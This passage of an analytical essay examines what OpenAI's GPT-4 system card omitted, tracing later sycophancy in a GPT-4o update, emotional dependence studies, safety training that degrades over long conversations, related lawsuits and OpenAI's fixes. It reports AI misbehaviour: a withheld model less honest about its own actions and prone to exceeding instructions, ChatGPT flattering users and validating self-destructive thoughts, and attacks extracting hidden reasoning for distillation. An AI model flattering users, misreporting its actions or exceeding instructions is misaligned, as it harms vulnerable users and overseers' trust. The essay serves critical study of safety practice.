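By November, OpenAI had also withheld a model, an option that its 2023 argument left out. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, presented holding models back as part of the company's normal practice, alongside several layers of protection.

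In that document, OpenAI also explains that it relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Once more people can use a model, alignment and controls on the wider system matter more. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone. It had made a similar point about safety training in the GPT-4 system card in 2023.

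All these layers apply only to OpenAI's own service, so they don't protect against a copy. In distillation, someone trains a second model on the first model's answers or reasoning, and the second can gain dangerous skills without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The improvement is very large if it holds outside OpenAI's test, but people can still train a model on the ordinary answers that every customer sees.

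Most of the evidence for these safeguards still comes from OpenAI, as it did in 2023. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with outside evaluators that the company announced in November 2026. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether the models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect this. California sued OpenAI in the same period, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

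## Problems the card mentioned only in passing or not at all

In the system card, OpenAI gave little or no space to three problems that later troubled the company. A chatbot may tell users what they want to hear, users may become emotionally attached to it, and its safety training may weaken during a long conversation. OpenAI designed most of GPT-4's safeguards to stop people who wanted something forbidden from the model, but these problems can arise with users who don't.

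A list of warnings can mislead readers by what it omits, even if every warning is right. The gaps over prompt injection, fine-tuning and image input have already come up. Anyone who starts from the news of 2025 and 2026 will find gaps in a document from 2023, so it is fair to count an omission against OpenAI only if the company had reason to expect the problem in March 2023 and could have looked for it in GPT-4.

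### One footnote on sycophancy

OpenAI mentioned sycophancy once, in a footnote to the card's introduction, describing it as a model's tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers. It added that this tendency "can worsen with scale" and cited earlier research, but gave no example, measurement or remedy.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a later model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system message that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

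In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

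As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.15 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.25 points ahead, but all three together put it 0.05 points behind, so training starts to favour flattery.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the reward, so flattering answers would do well on both. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

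OpenAI had good reason to expect sycophancy in March 2023. RLHF rewards the answers that raters prefer, so if raters liked being agreed with, training would teach the model to agree. The footnote left this out and mentioned only scale, which doesn't explain what happened in 2025, when OpenAI changed the training of an existing model. The company also used feedback more carefully in 2023. It collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false, then gathered more labelled comparisons before training the reward model. Those flags were at least complaints about accuracy, whereas a thumbs-up may mean only that the user was pleased.

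The card mentioned sycophancy but gave readers no reason to expect that OpenAI would have to withdraw a product update because of it.

### Emotional attachment

In the edited copy of the card, OpenAI presented its advice about a chatbot's personality and about claims that it is human as a way to prevent dependency. It used "dependency" to mean that users leave answers unchecked and lose skills. It did not discuss users who feel distressed without the chatbot or who see less of other people because of it.

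Two years later, OpenAI studied those effects with the MIT Media Lab in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic (a personal one each day, a non-personal one each day, or whatever the person liked).

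The table gives regression coefficients, which estimate how people's scores at the end of the study differed after adjusting for their starting scores, age and gender. The voice comparison also adjusts for time spent with the chatbot.

| Outcome | Engaging voice, compared with text | More time per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | +0.03 (could be chance) | −0.05 |
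| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Participants chose how long to talk, so the last column shows only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonelier, but someone having a bad month may also talk to a chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes for these changes, such as holidays or the season.

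The study also had few heavy users. People spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the researchers had asked for, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. After the first week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. These results are mildly reassuring about ordinary use but provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day.

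Some of the findings complicate OpenAI's advice about tone and personality. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, and people given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. The advantages of voice faded with longer use, and the neutral voice had the worst results. Its heavier users socialised less and showed more problematic use than comparable text users. Making a chatbot more businesslike might therefore not have protected its users.

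In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations that suggest heightened emotional attachment, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. With the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that April, 0.15% would be 750,000 people and 0.07% would be 350,000.

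These estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in crisis may turn to it. They are also sensitive to small errors, and OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. If its method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of a 0.15% estimate.

By then OpenAI had begun to test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on a new test of this and the October version scored 0.976, where higher is better. OpenAI wrote the test and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Still, such a large gain in under two months suggests that the problem had persisted mainly because it got too little attention, rather than because it was hard to fix.

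Emotional dependence on ChatGPT may have been foreseeable. Fang and colleagues cite research on emotional dependence among users of Replika, a companion chatbot older than GPT-4. Some of those users felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to look after. OpenAI's advice about seeming human also suggests that it had thought about the subject, but it addressed that advice to outside developers even though it ran ChatGPT itself. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice even a year earlier, which helps explain why the card emphasised mistakes and skills.

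### Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation

The card's list of harmful content that testers could get from GPT-4-early begins with advice or encouragement for self-harm. OpenAI measured how often its models produced such content when given prompts designed to elicit it, but the card did not discuss whether a safeguard that worked at the start of a conversation would still work hundreds of messages later.

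OpenAI addressed this on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, writing that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI also admitted that the classifiers backing up this training had sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and failed to block an answer.

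Small risks add up over a long conversation, as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts, even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each of 1,000 replies has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 63%. The problem OpenAI described in its statement is worse, because each reply's chance of being unsafe also rises as the conversation goes on.

OpenAI did not explain the cause, so the two explanations here are guesses. It could be mismatched generalization, if most of the safety training used short exchanges. The model's training in predicting text may also contribute, since a conversation that contains many sympathetic, agreeable replies makes another one more likely.

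Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI could have tested whether its answers to sensitive messages changed in long conversations. A basic test would have been to send the same message at the start of a new conversation and at the end of a very long one, then compare the answers. OpenAI noted in the card that the final model could handle longer text than the versions some outside testers had used, but mentioned this only because the added capacity might help the model act on its own.

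This evidence does not show whether GPT-4 would have failed. When Zhan and colleagues added earlier turns to a conversation, the original GPT-4 still refused their most demanding requests, but that is a much weaker test than weeks of conversation with a person in distress. OpenAI missed an obvious question, and asking it might or might not have revealed a fault in the model it was releasing.

### The Raine lawsuit

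OpenAI published its August statement after The New York Times reported on a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT (Edwards, 2025, *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*).

The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, Adam, to take his own life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they produced chat logs in which they claim it validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies the allegations. It argues that if the death can be attributed to any cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse, or "unforeseeable use", of ChatGPT.

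That phrase is a legal argument about one user, not a claim about the system card. OpenAI clearly expected people to bring up suicide. The card listed self-harm, and OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and respond with empathy. OpenAI also admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but that doesn't prove they did in Adam's.

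In November 2026, Hindustan Times still listed the case among the lawsuits facing OpenAI and reported no verdict or settlement. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in similar cases were waiting to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible. Eight state attorneys general have also filed separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

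Another case shows how the three problems could combine. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT agreed with his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him, and blames his "relationship" with the chatbot for both deaths. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed at the same time as a separate state suit on behalf of the mother's estate, without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are true, agreement, attachment and prolonged use reinforced each other, and a test of any one of them alone might have missed the danger.

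### What OpenAI added

OpenAI soon announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. It expected reasoning models to follow safety guidelines more consistently.

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the work, which involved more than 170 mental health experts, reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that the new model was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Their review is the closest of these results to an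 independent test, though it was part of OpenAI's own project.

The next update dealt with danger that builds up gradually, as when a question looks harmless on its own but not after what the same person wrote the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, written by a specially trained model. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

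| OpenAI's internal test | Improvement in safe responses |
| --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% |
| Suicide and self-harm, across conversations | 39% |
| Harm to others, across conversations | 52% |

OpenAI did not give the starting rates, which makes these figures hard to interpret. A 50% relative improvement could mean that the share of test conversations in which ChatGPT responded safely rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some apparently contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation. OpenAI found that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

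### Does "not comprehensive" excuse the gaps?

OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the document was "not comprehensive" and that it expected to learn more "about the issues discussed below". This was honest, and no company could list every way a new product might harm people. But the disclaimer could excuse any omission, so it can't help a reader judge the omission of long conversations. Long conversations also weren't among the issues OpenAI said it expected to learn more about.

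OpenAI acknowledged that the way it chose outside testers favoured the risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". A careful reader could have inferred that the card might miss harms that a therapist or a teacher would think of first.

OpenAI had outside researchers test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, a risk it called speculative, and it recruited forecasters to predict whether the release would speed up competition in AI. Both were reasonable subjects, and they show that OpenAI was willing to study uncertain risks. It could also have examined what happens when a lonely person talks to the model every night. The same imbalance remained in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that the safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user".

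A better defence is that the later products were different. They added voices and memory to the text-only product of March 2023, and OpenAI trained them with new reward signals for a much larger audience. The GPT-4 System Card couldn't have warned about a reward signal that OpenAI added in 2025, so the withdrawn GPT-4o update is only partly a miss. The same is true of attachment to an expressive voice, which GPT-4 didn't have. This defence is weakest for long conversations, because people could already have them with GPT-4, and OpenAI could have tested whether its safeguards held up.
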